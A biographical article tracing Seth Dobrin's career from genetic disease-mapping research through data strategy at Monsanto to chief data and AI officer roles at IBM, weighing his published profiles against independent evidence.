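# The career of Seth Dobrin, geneticist and IBM's first Global Chief AI Officer

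## Genetics training and early research

Seth Dobrin, IBM's first Global Chief AI Officer, trained as a geneticist. He received his doctorate from Arizona State University in 2004 and published research on inherited disease around that time. He later led data and digital strategy work at Monsanto, the seed and agrochemical company, and joined IBM in November 2016. By 2018 he was vice president and chief data officer of IBM Analytics. He then became Global Chief AI Officer, and he left the company in 2022. He has since run his own advisory firm, Qantm AI, served as president of the nonprofit Responsible AI Institute and chief executive of Trustwise, and become a general partner of the AI venture studio Silicon Sands.

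A chief data officer is the executive responsible for how an organisation manages and uses its data. A chief AI officer is responsible for the organisation's AI strategy, and often for its AI governance. Responsible AI means building and using AI so that it is fair, safe, explainable and accountable. IBM uses the related term "trustworthy AI".

Much of Dobrin's published biography comes from speaker profiles, podcast pages and press releases, and he or his employers supplied much of their content. His journal papers provide a good independent check on his years as a scientist.

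### Degrees

Dobrin earned both of his degrees at Arizona State. Creativity4Better's *Dr. Seth Dobrin*, the fullest of the profiles, lists a bachelor's degree in microbiology and a doctorate in molecular and cellular biology, with a focus on the genetics of mental illness. The technology publisher O'Reilly (2018) called the doctorate a PhD in genetics when introducing him as a conference speaker, and the page for Hindsight's podcast episode *Solving Real Human Problems Using AI* calls it a doctorate in human genetics.

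These are probably three descriptions of one degree. "Molecular and cellular biology" sounds like the name of a doctoral programme, and genetics was his subject within it. Neurotree's *Seth E. Dobrin, Ph.D*, an entry in an online family tree of scientists and their supervisors, lists the year as 2004, the dissertation as "Genomics of schizophrenia" and the adviser as Dietrich Stephan. Neurotree relies on its users for corrections, so this is weaker evidence than a university record would be, but it fits the publications. Stephan, who directed neurogenomics at the Translational Genomics Research Institute (TGen), a nonprofit in Phoenix, co-wrote four of the six Dobrin papers described below.

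### Autozygosity mapping and the TSPYL gene

A 2004 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, reporting the search for a disease gene, best shows what Dobrin's field did. *Mapping of sudden infant death with dysgenesis of the testes syndrome (SIDDT)* (Puffenberger, Hu-Lince and colleagues, 2004), on which Dobrin was fifth of 17 authors, described a lethal disorder in 21 infants from nine sibships (sets of brothers and sisters) among the Old Order Amish of Pennsylvania. All the infants died before their first birthday, when their hearts and breathing suddenly stopped, according to TGen's *Researchers Identify Gene for a Primary Form of Sudden Infant Death Syndrome* (2004). Major medical centres had tested many of them and found nothing wrong. Some of the boys had underdeveloped testes.

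The disorder is recessive, so a child falls ill only by inheriting a faulty copy of the gene from each parent. Parents with a single faulty copy are healthy. In a small community whose members marry one another, the mother's faulty copy and the father's may both descend from the same ancestor. The child then has two copies of the same ancestral piece of DNA, which geneticists call autozygous. This piece is much longer than the gene, because DNA passes from parent to child in large blocks. Paired chromosomes swap segments in each generation, which trims the block from its ends, but after a dozen generations a few million bases (DNA letters) around the gene can still be intact.

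Autozygosity mapping uses that leftover block to find the gene, without requiring any prior idea of what the gene does. Researchers read markers across the genome of each affected person, usually single-nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), which are positions where people commonly differ by one DNA letter. A person with the same letter on both chromosomes is homozygous at that SNP, so an autozygous block shows up as an unbroken run of homozygous SNPs. The researchers look for a run with the same letters in every affected person, and the disease gene should lie inside it.

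*Application of Genome-Wide Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing* dates the method to 1987. SNP arrays, chips that read thousands of genetic markers at once, made it fast and let it cover essentially the whole genome. The method depends on the assumption that the disease comes from a homozygous change inherited from a fairly recent common ancestor. If that assumption is wrong, the shared run of markers may be unrelated to the disease.

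For the Amish infants the array had 11,555 SNPs. The human genome is about 3 billion bases long, so the spacing works out as follows:

3,000,000,000 / 11,555 ≈ 260,000 bases between markers

The scan narrowed the search to an interval of 3.6 million bases on chromosome 6, which would hold about 14 markers at that spacing. Fourteen markers would be thin evidence if they came from a single patient. *Parallel Genotyping of Over 10,000 SNPs Using a One-Primer Assay* describes an array of this type and gives 0.38 as the average chance that a person has two different letters at a marker, so the chance of being homozygous is 0.62. If markers were independent, a given run of 14 would all be homozygous with probability 0.62¹⁴, or about 1 in 800. But such a run could start at some 11,500 places in the genome, so one patient would show around 14 of them by chance.

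The team mapped the disorder with DNA from four affected infants and their parents, and having four patients greatly changes the odds of a chance match. A heterozygosity of 0.38 implies that the two letters at a typical marker have frequencies of about 0.745 and 0.255. The chance that four unrelated people are all homozygous for the same letter is 0.745⁸ + 0.255⁸, or about 0.095, and over 14 markers it falls to roughly 5 in 10¹⁵. This rough calculation overstates the strength of the evidence, because neighbouring SNPs tend to be inherited together and the infants came from a population whose members share long stretches of DNA for reasons unrelated to the disease.

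Geneticists usually measure the strength of such evidence with a lod score. This is the base-10 logarithm of how many times more probable the family data are if a marker lies near the disease gene than if it does not, so a score of 3 means odds of 1,000 to 1. Puffenberger and the other authors plotted a score for each SNP and analysed the array data with VARIA, software from Silicon Genetics.

The interval contained 27 genes. One of them, TSPYL, is active in both the brainstem and the testes, matching the two signs of the disorder, and TGen gave this match as the reason for suspecting the gene. Sequencing then revealed one extra letter, a G, in TSPYL. Cells read DNA in groups of three letters, called codons, so an extra letter shifts every group after it. This one disrupts the reading from codon 153 and ends the protein early, at codon 169. In laboratory tests, the shortened protein, unlike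 the normal one, did not gather in the cell nucleus.

The families provided more persuasive evidence. Reuters Health's *Mutations Found To Be Responsible For One Form Of Sudden Infant Death* reported that the team sequenced the gene in all 42 members of the pedigree. Every affected person had two faulty copies, every parent of an affected child had one, and no healthy sibling had two, as expected for a recessive disease gene. A second candidate in the interval, TSPYL4, had no changes in its protein-coding sequence. TGen said the whole search took less than two months.

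TSPYL was an easy case for the method. *Genetic Mapping and Exome Sequencing Identify Variants Associated with Five Novel Diseases* (Puffenberger, Jinks and colleagues, 2012) reviewed work at the Clinic for Special Children in Strasburg, Pennsylvania, which cares for Amish and Mennonite children and was TGen's partner in the 2004 study. Since 2004 the clinic had mapped 28 disorders but failed to find the responsible gene for 11 of them. In the seven disorders that the paper revisited, the shared blocks contained 79 genes on average, compared with 27 for the infant-death syndrome. Two of the seven had also needed a denser array. One of those had a block of only 1.6 million bases, where an array with the 2004 spacing would have about six markers.

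It is hard to tell from the author list what Dobrin did in the 2004 study. By convention in biomedicine, the first author did most of the work and the last led the group. Erik Puffenberger of the clinic was first and Stephan was last. Dobrin's place, fifth of 17, indicates a real contribution of unknown size, which is about what one would expect of a doctoral student in Stephan's group.

### Epilepsy, mental illness and the two reviews

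Dobrin was again fifth author, this time of eight, on a paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Recessive symptomatic focal epilepsy and mutant contactin-associated protein-like 2* (Strauss, Puffenberger and colleagues, 2006) described Old Order Amish children with severe epilepsy who had two faulty copies of the gene CNTNAP2. The gene encodes a protein that clusters potassium channels at the gaps in the insulation of nerve fibres, where the nerve signal is renewed. The children's seizures began in early childhood and did not respond to treatment. All of the children then lost language and developed intellectual disability and aggressive behaviour. Surgeons removed brain tissue from some patients, but the seizures came back. The removed tissue had less of the protein than normal, and its nerve cells had not migrated properly during development. The CNTNAP2 paper is much better known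 than the TSPYL paper, with 573 citations in the Scopus database against 125.

His work closer to his dissertation topic yielded less. He was third of eight authors on McKeane, Meyer and colleagues (2005), *No causative DLL4 mutations in periodic catatonia patients from 15q15 linked families*. The group had earlier linked periodic catatonia, a subtype of schizophrenia, to a region of chromosome 15 in a set of German families, with a lod score of 3.57, or odds of about 3,700 to 1 in favor of linkage. A gene in that region, DLL4, looked promising because it is active in the developing forebrain. The researchers screened it in three patients and two unrelated controls and found one rare variant that altered the protein. But the variant was not consistently inherited with the illness in the extended family, so they ruled it out as the cause in that family.

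Dobrin was eighth of nine authors on *Candidate Gene Analysis of 21q22* (Roche, Cassidy and colleagues, 2007), which tested a gene called S100B for association with bipolar disorder in 125 patients and their parents. Two SNPs were associated with the disorder, at p-values of 0.022 and 0.031. Results that close to the usual 0.05 threshold are suggestive at best when researchers test several markers, and candidate-gene findings in psychiatry from that period have a poor record of replication.

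The remaining two papers are reviews, both in *Expert Review of Molecular Diagnostics*. Neurotree lists two authors for the 2003 review, "Integrating microarrays into disease-gene identification strategies", with Dobrin first and Stephan second. It is the only one of the six papers with Dobrin as first author. Microarrays are chips with thousands of DNA probes that can measure how active genes are or, like the SNP arrays above, detect which variants a person has. The 2006 review, "Clinical applications of whole-genome association studies", by Motsinger, Ritchie and Dobrin, covers the method that would soon displace family studies for common diseases. In these studies, researchers compare the frequencies of very many SNPs in people with and without a disease, and the participants need not be related.

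These six papers are about half of Dobrin's output. Rankless' *Seth Dobrin*, an automated index, lists 12 papers and 760 citations. That is a respectable record for someone who left research early, and it supports the profiles' claim that he published in leading medical journals.

### The machine-learning claim

According to O'Reilly's profile, Dobrin was also involved in "some of the first applications of machine learning to large-scale genetic ..." during his research on psychiatric disorders. If true, this would make him an AI practitioner from the start of his career. Hindsight's profile places similar work at Monsanto, where it says he pioneered early machine-learning algorithms. Neither profile names a paper or a project.

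Autozygosity mapping does not need machine learning, which fits a model to examples so that it can predict or classify new cases. The researcher decides in advance what pattern to look for, and the computer finds the places that match. Even lod scores, a classical statistic, add little once the shared run is visible on a plot, according to *Application of Genome-Wide Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing*. For the 2012 study, which cites both of Dobrin's Amish papers for its mapping method, the clinic analysed its array data in custom Microsoft Excel spreadsheets. The two psychiatric papers tested single genes, also with ordinary genetic methods.

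The reviews are more likely to involve machine learning. By 2003 other researchers were using learning algorithms to sort tumours by their gene activity, and Rankless lists three of Dobrin's papers under "Gene expression and cancer classification". But the index assigns those labels automatically, and reviews mostly survey other people's methods. The claim is therefore unproven, though the dissertation or the other half of his papers could still support it. The gene-mapping papers do show early experience with large genetic data sets. More than 11,000 markers per person was a lot in 2004, even though the mapping included only four affected infants and their parents.

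In a press article, *AI expert Dobrin uses ‘bully pulpit’ to warn of tech bias*, Miller (2023) called Dobrin a geneticist who "helped map the human genome". If this refers to the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the full human DNA sequence, nothing in these papers supports it, though they used the project's results. The description is fair if it loosely means that he helped locate disease genes. Dobrin told Miller that the move from genetics to AI was "not so off the wall". He made the same case while at IBM on EqualAI's podcast *In AI We Trust?*, where he explained how his doctorate helped him in AI work.

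### Employers before Monsanto

Creativity4Better lists five organisations for which Dobrin "led key medical research initiatives" as a scientist, without dates or any evident order: TGen, the Marshfield Clinic Research Institute, Motorola's corporate research laboratories in Phoenix, RiboMed Biotechnologies and "Genometrics Genomics Incorporated", probably the microarray firm Genometrix. His papers with Stephan support the connection to TGen. Marshfield Clinic is among the affiliations on the 2006 epilepsy paper, so Dobrin was probably there by then. The claim that he "led" research is harder to support, at least for TGen, where Stephan was the senior scientist on the work they published together.

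The same list includes Primary Structure, Inc. Identity Testing, a business that Dobrin is said to have founded. The profile does not include when it was founded, who its customers were, or what became of it.

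## Data science and digital strategy at Monsanto

Dobrin worked at Monsanto until he joined IBM in November 2016, but it is unclear when he started. *Calyxt Names IBM's Global Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer, Dr. Seth Dobrin*, a 2021 announcement in Seed World that he was joining the plant biotechnology company as an adviser, places his time at Monsanto after he directed the Center of Medical Genetics at the Marshfield Clinic. It mentions "roles of increasing responsibility" at Monsanto, without titles or dates. He was probably at Marshfield in 2006, so he most likely joined Monsanto later. The announcement also lists an adjunct post at Iowa State University and a seat on the board of the Science Center of Iowa. These ties may date from his years at Monsanto, which had plant breeders in Ankeny, Iowa.

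His last two jobs at the company are clearer. The programme for an IBM event on June 6, 2016, *Apache Spark™ Maker Community Event*, lists him as director of Digital Strategies. He was designing the strategy for Monsanto's digital transformation, including changes to its culture and operations. Before that, he led efforts to rethink how the company used data and data science. That earlier job may be the "Director, The Data Platform" post listed in me.sh's profile *Seth Dobrin*, which also mentions work on applied genotyping (reading the DNA of plants) and on IT strategy for genomics. The profile is weak evidence because it is undated and looks machine-written, though the jobs it describes would be natural for a geneticist moving into data work.

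### Choosing seeds in the laboratory

Dobrin described how Monsanto selected seeds in a video interview at the June event with theCUBE, the streaming channel of the technology news site SiliconANGLE, which Danes (2016) summarised in *New answers to old questions*. Breeders cross promising plants and search the offspring for the best combinations of genes. Traditionally they planted the offspring and waited for the harvest, but Monsanto read DNA from the seeds in a laboratory and planted only the promising ones. The test left the seed alive, so "we can put that seed in the ground, and it will grow," Dobrin said.

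Reading every marker in every seed would cost too much, so Monsanto measured some markers and inferred the rest from them, a method called imputation. *Data science at Monsanto* (2018), the company's own account in an INFORMS magazine for operations researchers, reports that for corn the laboratory typically measured around 1,000 markers per seed, and software estimated another 50,000 using what Monsanto knew about the seed's ancestors and siblings.

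Like autozygosity mapping, imputation relies on the large blocks of DNA that pass from parent to child. Suppose that a breeder crosses two inbred lines, P and Q, and then takes a seed from the resulting hybrid. An inbred plant has the same letter on both chromosomes at nearly every marker, so one letter is enough to describe it. The laboratory has already read seven neighbouring markers in P and Q. In the seed it reads only markers 1, 4 and 7. This invented example follows the chromosome that the seed received from one side:

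| Marker | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line P | A | C | G | T | A | G | C |
| Line Q | G | T | A | C | G | T | T |
| Seed, measured | A | ? | ? | T | ? | ? | T |
| Seed, imputed | A | C | G | T | A (2/3) | T (2/3) | T |

The software first matches the measured letters to the parents. Markers 1 and 4 came from P, and marker 7 came from Q. If marker 2 or 3 had come from Q, the chromosome would have had to switch from P to Q and back again within three short gaps. With a 1% chance of a switch in each gap, no switch is about 3,300 times as likely as two switches, so the software fills in P's letters, C and G, at markers 2 and 3.

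The chromosome must have switched from P to Q between markers 4 and 7, almost certainly just once, and the switch is equally likely to be in any of the three gaps. Marker 5 came from Q only if the switch is in the first gap, so it has P's letter, A, with probability 2/3. Marker 6 likewise has Q's letter, T, with probability 2/3.

Breeders can use these uncertain letters too. Monsanto fed the markers into genome-wide selection, which predicts a plant's performance from its DNA. The model uses past field results to estimate how much each marker's letter raises or lowers the yield, then adds up the effects for a new seed. If an A at marker 5 added 3 bushels an acre, the model could count 2 for this seed.

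Dobrin said Monsanto used Apache Spark for the imputation. Spark is open-source software that spreads a computation over many machines. It suits this job because filling in one seed's missing markers takes little computing and mostly doesn't depend on the results for other seeds.

"All of this happens in silico now," Dobrin told theCUBE, meaning on computers, which he said saved field work, labour and natural resources. This was true of the early screening, but INFORMS describes thousands of field trials still under way in 2018. Monsanto claimed there that moving early tests into the laboratory let it evaluate roughly five times as many corn varieties each season and release products a year sooner. The interviewers asked Dobrin how much yields had risen, but Danes reported no figure.

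### The comparison with Mendel

Dobrin said in the interview that Gregor Mendel, the founder of genetics, would have had to grow 3 trillion plants with the methods of his time to find one genetic combination that Monsanto could find in the laboratory. Danes did not report how Dobrin arrived at the figure. Simple arithmetic gives a similar number, though this is an illustration and not Dobrin's own calculation.

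Cross two inbred lines that differ at a certain site in the genome, and every plant in the first generation has one copy of the wanted variant. If those plants fertilise themselves, pollen and egg each carry the variant half the time. A quarter of the second generation therefore has two copies. If a plant needs two copies at each of *n* independent sites, one plant in 4ⁿ qualifies:

- 10 sites: one in about 1 million
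- 20 sites: one in about 1.1 trillion
- 21 sites: one in about 4.4 trillion

Three trillion plants would correspond to 20 or 21 sites. For 20 sites, that many plants would give a 93% chance of finding at least one that qualifies. Corn has only ten pairs of chromosomes, so some of the 20 sites would share a chromosome and the true odds would differ somewhat.

The comparison fairly shows how hopeless a blind search would be, but it exaggerates what the laboratory saved, because Monsanto did not test 3 trillion seeds either. Breeders with DNA markers can reach the same combination in stages. With 20 sites, about one second-generation plant in 315 has at least one copy of the wanted variant at every site. A breeder can identify that plant by its markers, breed from it and select again. Repeating this could produce the full set within several generations, with some thousands of seeds tested. Mendel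 could not have done this by eye, because most variants that affect yield have no visible effect of their own.

### Climate data and services for farmers

A corn variety with good genes can do well in one field and badly in another. Dobrin told theCUBE that this was why Monsanto had bought The Climate Corporation, a San Francisco company that sells farmers advice based on weather and field data. He said predictions failed because customers farmed in different climates, a problem he called "black gold syndrome." The name probably alludes to the dark, rich soil of the American Midwest, where a seed may do better than elsewhere. Detailed data on local growing conditions would help Monsanto deliver what it had promised to each customer.

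Harvard's *Monsanto & Climate Corp* reports that Monsanto paid $930 million for the company in 2013 and combined its own seed and crop-protection data with Climate's data from sources such as government satellites. Dobrin's explanation fits this, but it is an employee's account of a three-year-old deal, and there is no sign that he took part in it. Monsanto also had a second motive. In his talk at the same event, Dobrin said that Monsanto was becoming a digital agriculture company and selling digital services to growers, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Spark experts weigh in on business impact, AI ecosystem* (2016). He also called it more of a genetics and genomics company than an agricultural one.

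The talk also covered the use of Spark to classify growing environments from large amounts of data about places and times. *Join us in the Apache Spark Maker Event* (Ruiz, 2016), IBM's invitation to the event, had advertised Monsanto's use of Spark and the statistical language R to optimise its supply chain, which was probably part of the same work. Monsanto has to grow the seed it sells, and INFORMS describes how the company divided its production fields into environmental zones and planted each product in the zones that suited it best, which raised seed production without adding land.

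### The company's programme and Dobrin's share

Jim Swanson, Monsanto's chief information officer since about 2013, led its digital programme. Swanson told High (2016) that he was responsible for all the company's IT systems and data, across about 67 countries. His programme had five "pillars": operational excellence, business productivity, customer centricity, revenue enablement and disruptive innovation. Dobrin's brief overlapped with several of these, and he presumably worked within the programme, though his reporting line is unclear.

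In The Enterprisers Project's *Monsanto CIO shares ways technology is being used to improve customer experience*, Swanson said that Monsanto had cut its infrastructure costs for years without investing enough in the future. One of his first programmes strengthened cybersecurity, modernised the company's systems and moved work to the cloud. He also wanted to give farmers consistent advice through call centres, sales staff and apps. Monsanto used text messages to reach small farmers in India.

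Others had started Monsanto's data science work before Dobrin became director of Digital Strategies, and some of it before he finished his doctorate. *Molecular Markers in a Commercial Breeding Program* (Eathington, Crosbie and colleagues, 2007) dates Monsanto's decision to select for complex traits with DNA markers to the late 1990s. The University of Chicago's *Nalini Polavarapu, PhD* describes Polavarapu as Monsanto's first data scientist and an important builder of its data science programme.

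Tim Williamson, another Monsanto data scientist, led a team that built software for the genetics data. In a 2015 talk, *Graphs are feeding the world*, he described the company's six years of work on drawing better inferences from that data. Software Engineering Daily's *Data Science at Monsanto with Tim Williamson* (2016) covers his use of graph databases, which store the links between items, to record the ancestry of plants. Imputation needs that kind of record. By September 2016, more than 150 developers, data scientists and applications at Monsanto had access to a data service from this work, according to Neo Technology (2016), which sold the database. According to the podcast page, Williamson and a small group of engineers "dramatically shifted the culture" around data at Monsanto. Cultural change was also part of Dobrin's job.

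Dobrin's later biographies differ in how much credit they give him. O'Reilly said that he "led" the data science transformation of a Fortune 500 company, evidently Monsanto, along with its move to the cloud and its adoption of Agile, a way of developing software in short cycles. *Seth Dobrin, PhD* (2018), from the Qatari computing research institute QCRI, uses the more modest phrase "a leader in". This is easier to believe, since Swanson ran the move to the cloud and several people built the data science.

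The Org's promotional profile, *Seth Dobrin, Ph.D. (He/Him)*, makes a much larger claim. It credits him with using AI and data science at Monsanto to create "billions of dollars in value", but gives no supporting calculation. Monsanto's best-known data science platform, science@scale, let its scientists share their models and run them on rented cloud computers. The company's figures for the platform, reported by High (2017) in *Monsanto's CIO Develops Data Science Platform of the Future*, are far smaller, at over $15 million in savings and $17 million in additional US sales. Monsanto's net sales in 2017 were $14.6 billion. Better breeding over many years could well have been worth billions to the company, but that would have been the work of a great many people, and it began in the 1990s.

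Dobrin's part in science@scale is uncertain. He may have contributed to the early work, since Swanson's team launched the platform some time after February 2016 and it included Spark tools like those he had described. But Swanson accepted a *Forbes* innovation award for it on October 16, 2017, eleven months after Dobrin had joined IBM. In AgroPages' *Monsanto earns Forbes CIO Innovation Award for science@scale analytics platform* (2017), Bobby Brauer, who led Monsanto's breeding field systems, says that in less than a year the company had gone from modelling a few fields on desktop computers to placing zones automatically across its whole North American breeding network. Much of that growth probably came after Dobrin left.

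### Contacts with IBM

Spark was also Dobrin's main link to IBM. In June 2015 IBM promised to put more than 3,500 researchers and developers to work on Spark projects and to open a Spark Technology Center in San Francisco, as AIwire (2015) reported. The center was meant to make Spark ready for large companies and encourage them to adopt it, according to theCUBE's *How IBM handles complexities in Apache Spark for enterprise adoption* (2017). Dobrin served on its advisory board, according to O'Reilly, which gave no dates. He probably joined while at Monsanto, since companies usually fill such boards with outsiders.

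He was a useful speaker for IBM, which had invested $300 million in Spark by June 2016. At the event that month he shared the keynote session, "The Business Value of Spark", with a vice president of IBM Analytics, the division he joined five months later. It is unclear whether Monsanto bought IBM's own Spark products. When IBM launched a Spark-based development service the day after the event, it named Bernhardt Furniture and USA Cycling among its examples, but not Monsanto (IBM, 2016). Science@scale ran on infrastructure such as Amazon's and Google's clouds.

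Dobrin spoke at a second IBM event on September 23, 2016, a summit in Boston for chief data officers and other senior data executives. SiliconANGLE's *Watch LIVE* (2016) put the expected attendance at more than 130. TheCUBE interviewed him there with Gene Kolker, a chief data officer at IBM, and SiliconANGLE's *How to position the CDO role to best use data* (2016) summarised the conversation. Dobrin said the exchange of ideas helped him with the cultural side of making Monsanto more digital, with putting the customer first, and with finding new revenue. He discussed finding other uses within the company for the geospatial data that Monsanto routinely collected for farming. He also argued that letting machines handle routine tasks would free creative people for innovation.

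Kolker contrasted the chief data officer with the chief information officer, who manages the use of IT. Dobrin called the chief data officer's role important and linked it to the officer's ability to shape the company's culture around data and analytics. He did not hold such a post at Monsanto, where Swanson was responsible for both IT and data. Less than ten weeks later, IBM hired Dobrin as vice president and chief data officer of IBM Analytics. How IBM recruited him is unclear, but by then he had appeared at two of its events in six months, the second of which was about the kind of job he took.

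## Chief data officer and then Global Chief AI Officer at IBM

From November 2016, Dobrin worked at IBM Analytics, the division that sold IBM's data and analytics software. According to QCRI, he was responsible for transforming the division's own operations with data and analytics. He also advised clients and helped shape IBM's products to suit other chief data officers.

His post seems to have expanded in 2019 from IBM Analytics to Cloud and Cognitive Software, a broader part of the company. SiliconANGLE's *Q&A* (2019) called him chief data officer of IBM Analytics in June, and the wider title appears around the end of the year in MarTech Series' *IBM Data Science Elite Team Helps Propel IBM to #1*, a reprinted IBM press release. ITWeb's speaker profile says he joined in 2016 to transform Cloud and Cognitive Software, but it probably applies his later role to that date. Neither post covered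 all of IBM, which also had a Global Chief Data Office (SiliconANGLE, 2019).

The public record of Dobrin's work with clients is much fuller than that of his work inside IBM. In the June 2019 interview, he said he taught clients the methods IBM itself used. He also compared IBM's shift from one-off sales to subscriptions with similar changes at banks, oil companies and Monsanto. He gave no figures for how his work had changed IBM internally.

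### The Data Science Elite team

After joining IBM, Dobrin visited as many customers as he could. He found three reasons why their data teams produced little of value, according to DataIQ, a membership organisation for data leaders. The teams ran experiments instead of starting from a business problem, expected one "data scientist" to have every skill, and did not work in short cycles that each produced results. His answer was the Data Science Elite team, which worked alongside clients on their first projects for free.

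QCRI dates the team to late 2017, and IBM launched it publicly on March 16, 2018 (BigDATAwire, *IBM Launches New Cloud for Data Science and Engineering*, 2018). DataIQ puts the official launch in February 2017, only three months after Dobrin arrived, which is hard to reconcile with the other accounts. A team member's July 2019 post, *Meet the Data Science and AI Elite Team!* (McGarry, 2019), described the team as two years in the making, so some of the work may have begun in mid-2017.

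The Data Science Elite team had 30 people and about 50 clients at its launch, according to Computer Weekly's *IBM sets up no-fee Data Science Elite team*. Data engineers prepared the data and machine learning engineers built the models. Specialists in decision optimisation used mathematics to choose the best plan from many, and "data journalists" presented the results to executives. IBM expected the team to grow to 200 people within a few years. It had nearly 100 by July 2019 and about the same number that December.

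IBM promoted the team's members as some of the best data scientists in the world. MacSurfer's *Here's what you need to make IBM's Data Science Elite Team* describes a more ordinary group, with a quarter early in their careers and another quarter highly experienced. About 15% came from elsewhere in IBM. Candidates took a coding test and then wrote code with a senior member over video. Those hired could expect to travel 75% of the time.

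Dobrin gave VentureBeat (2019) a step-by-step account of a typical engagement:

1. IBM and the client's chief technology officer agreed on a real problem and how much of it to tackle.
2. In a workshop of one or two days, the team and the client's own specialists worked out which business decision the model should improve. They also checked that the client had enough good data.
3. Three "sprints", or short work cycles, followed. The first gathered the data and built features, the input variables of a model. The second developed the features and produced a first model, and the third tuned it.
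4. The team delivered the model as an API, an interface through which the client's other software could send it data and receive predictions. IBM usually left the client to connect the two.
5. The client then took over, hired IBM's services arm, or split the cost of a 12-week extension with IBM.

Sprints ideally lasted two weeks, so three sprints fit within the four to six weeks that VentureBeat gives for a project. Some took longer. In an earlier interview, TechTarget's *How IBM's data science team quickens users' AI projects*, Dobrin gave a limit of 90 days and said he usually assigned three or four people. Clients had to contribute at least as many, because the purpose was to teach them the method.

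IBM offered the service free for commercial reasons, hoping that a successful first project would lead to paid work. The team usually arrived while a customer was evaluating IBM software or just after a purchase. In *Helping Data Science Flourish*, the IBM blog post announcing the service, Dobrin (2018) valued an engagement at up to $200,000 at typical rates and told interested readers to contact their IBM sales team. Clients also got IBM's software free for up to 90 days. Dobrin told theCUBE that he wanted to minimise the "activation energy" for clients, a chemistry term for the energy needed to start a reaction (SiliconANGLE's *IBM Analytics helps Niagara Bottling shrink wrap using data science* (2018)).

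By December 2019 the team had completed 130 engagements at 115 companies. Dobrin told VentureBeat that almost all were successes from the client's perspective, but he also described a problem with one at Nedbank, a South African bank. Nedbank wanted to know which cash machines were about to fail and which to repair first. Three of its managers asked for a schedule that put the most valuable machines first, and IBM built one. Other groups at the bank then pointed out that Johannesburg's traffic was so bad that drivers' time cost far more than the bank could gain from this schedule. Dobrin concluded that projects must involve the people who do the work, not only their managers.

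The workshop was also a response to failure. At first the team believed clients who said their data was ready, but often it wasn't, and 12-week engagements stretched to 24 weeks while IBM's staff put the data in order.

There is little outside evidence of results. Niagara Bottling hoped to cut the cost of plastic wrap for its 16 million pallets a year by 15 to 20%, but had no results when its manager appeared with Dobrin in September 2018. IBM's release quotes the marketing company Wunderman Thompson Data as saying that its new models outperformed the old ones by 200% or more, without specifying the measure. In the release, IBM also credits the team with helping it gain the largest share of the AI market by revenue, as ranked by the research firm IDC. The team had a hundred people and didn't charge for its work, so it can't have contributed much of that revenue directly.

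### ExxonMobil and cultural change

Dobrin's largest example in the June 2019 interview was ExxonMobil's upstream business, which finds and extracts oil and gas. The business had tens or hundreds of petabytes of constantly changing data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). IBM first helped the company build a platform that could handle this much data, using IBM's tools and open-source software, and taught its staff new ways of working. ExxonMobil then wanted machine learning to help its geophysicists decide where to drill. Dobrin said these decisions were worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

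The order matters because a model can't learn from surveys that its builders can't find or combine. A later account, AI, Data & Analytics Network's *ExxonMobil's Well-Oiled Enterprise Data and Analytics Approach*, supports the first stage. It describes a central store for ExxonMobil's data and reports, without citing a source, that preparing the data became 40% more efficient. It also mentions work with IBM on applying AI to seismic surveys, but not whether ExxonMobil drilled better wells as a result.

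Dobrin also talked at length about cultural change in the same interview. He believed the chief data officer's whole role was to "drive fundamental change in the business", which meant making people uncomfortable enough to give up preconceived ideas while keeping them excited. As evidence, he cited double-digit productivity gains he had seen in unnamed business journals. Culture explains only some of his team's setbacks. Nedbank's repair schedule failed because the wrong people had set its goal, but the engagements that doubled in length did so because of bad data.

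According to the outline of his 2021 SEMI conference talk, *Trustworthy AI*, the biggest barriers to companies' use of AI were now ethics, governance and the lack of a diverse "ecosystem", rather than the technology. In an interview with Hyperight, a Swedish events company, he cited a Gartner survey in which 18% of chief executives in 2021 saw AI as the technology with the most impact on their industry, down from 29% a year earlier. He blamed this disappointment on companies treating AI as a technical challenge instead of a human one, an explanation the survey doesn't test.

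In June 2019, Dobrin told theCUBE that the biggest challenge in putting AI into routine use was integrating AI and data into a company's operations. Software teams already had automated pipelines that tested and released each code change. Dobrin's team was leading an IBM-wide effort to bring data and models into the same pipelines. He said data pipelines change over weeks or months, not hours or days, so a company can build them once and then maintain them.

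Models also need checking after release. Dobrin later said this was because a machine-learning model keeps learning, whereas finished software does not change. This is misleading for most business systems, where the model stays the same until someone retrains it. The advice to monitor models continuously is still sound, because the world changes. A fraud model trained on last year's purchases, for example, gets worse as criminals find new tricks.

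### One AI strategy for four businesses

IBM probably made Dobrin its Global Chief AI Officer in February 2021. The date comes from an interviewer's question in Corinium Intelligence's *Top 100 Data Innovator 2022*, which Dobrin answered without correcting it. He had the title by May 12, 2021, when SiliconANGLE's *AI builds its future at the edge* used it. According to SEMI's 2021 profile of him, he led the corporate AI strategy and was responsible for connecting AI development with business value.

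Dobrin told Corinium that IBM's AI strategy had been "pretty diffuse" until about a year earlier. IBM had four businesses, in research, consulting, software and infrastructure, and he said part of his role was to bring them together around areas where the company had an advantage. It is unclear whether he controlled any of their AI budgets. The strategy was to make Watson, IBM's AI brand, "the AI for business", meaning AI that understood the language of business, automated its processes and earned trust.

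Trustworthy AI was the focus for 2021, and AI at the edge was next. Edge AI runs near where data is produced, such as on a device in a shop or factory, instead of in a distant data centre. Dobrin gave SiliconANGLE the example of card fraud, saying IBM had worked with "a couple of banks" to train models in the cloud and run them on the mainframe that processed the payments, so the bank could score a payment in under a millisecond without sending data elsewhere.

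Dobrin said that "the future of AI is edge," because a solution that worked there would work anywhere between the edge and the data centre. That is reasonable for small, fast models, but not for the large language models that soon dominated the field, many of which are too big for edge devices. Dobrin did predict in the Corinium interview that large language models would find real production uses in 2022.

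### Human-centered and trustworthy AI

Dobrin called his approach "human-centered AI". He didn't coin the term (Stanford University opened an institute with that name in 2019), but he defined a specific procedure for it. He told Corinium that a team should first ask who will use a system and whom it will affect. It should also ask what problem the system solves and how it would make someone's life better, cheaper or faster. The answers show which biases to look for, what explanations people will need and how much privacy matters.

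Recruiters use a hiring model, for example, but it also affects the applicants, who never see it. A team that thought only about recruiters might make the model fast and easy to use without checking whether it favours men or younger people. Dobrin told Hyperight that a large North American retailer had come to IBM with this worry and now monitored its hiring models for bias.

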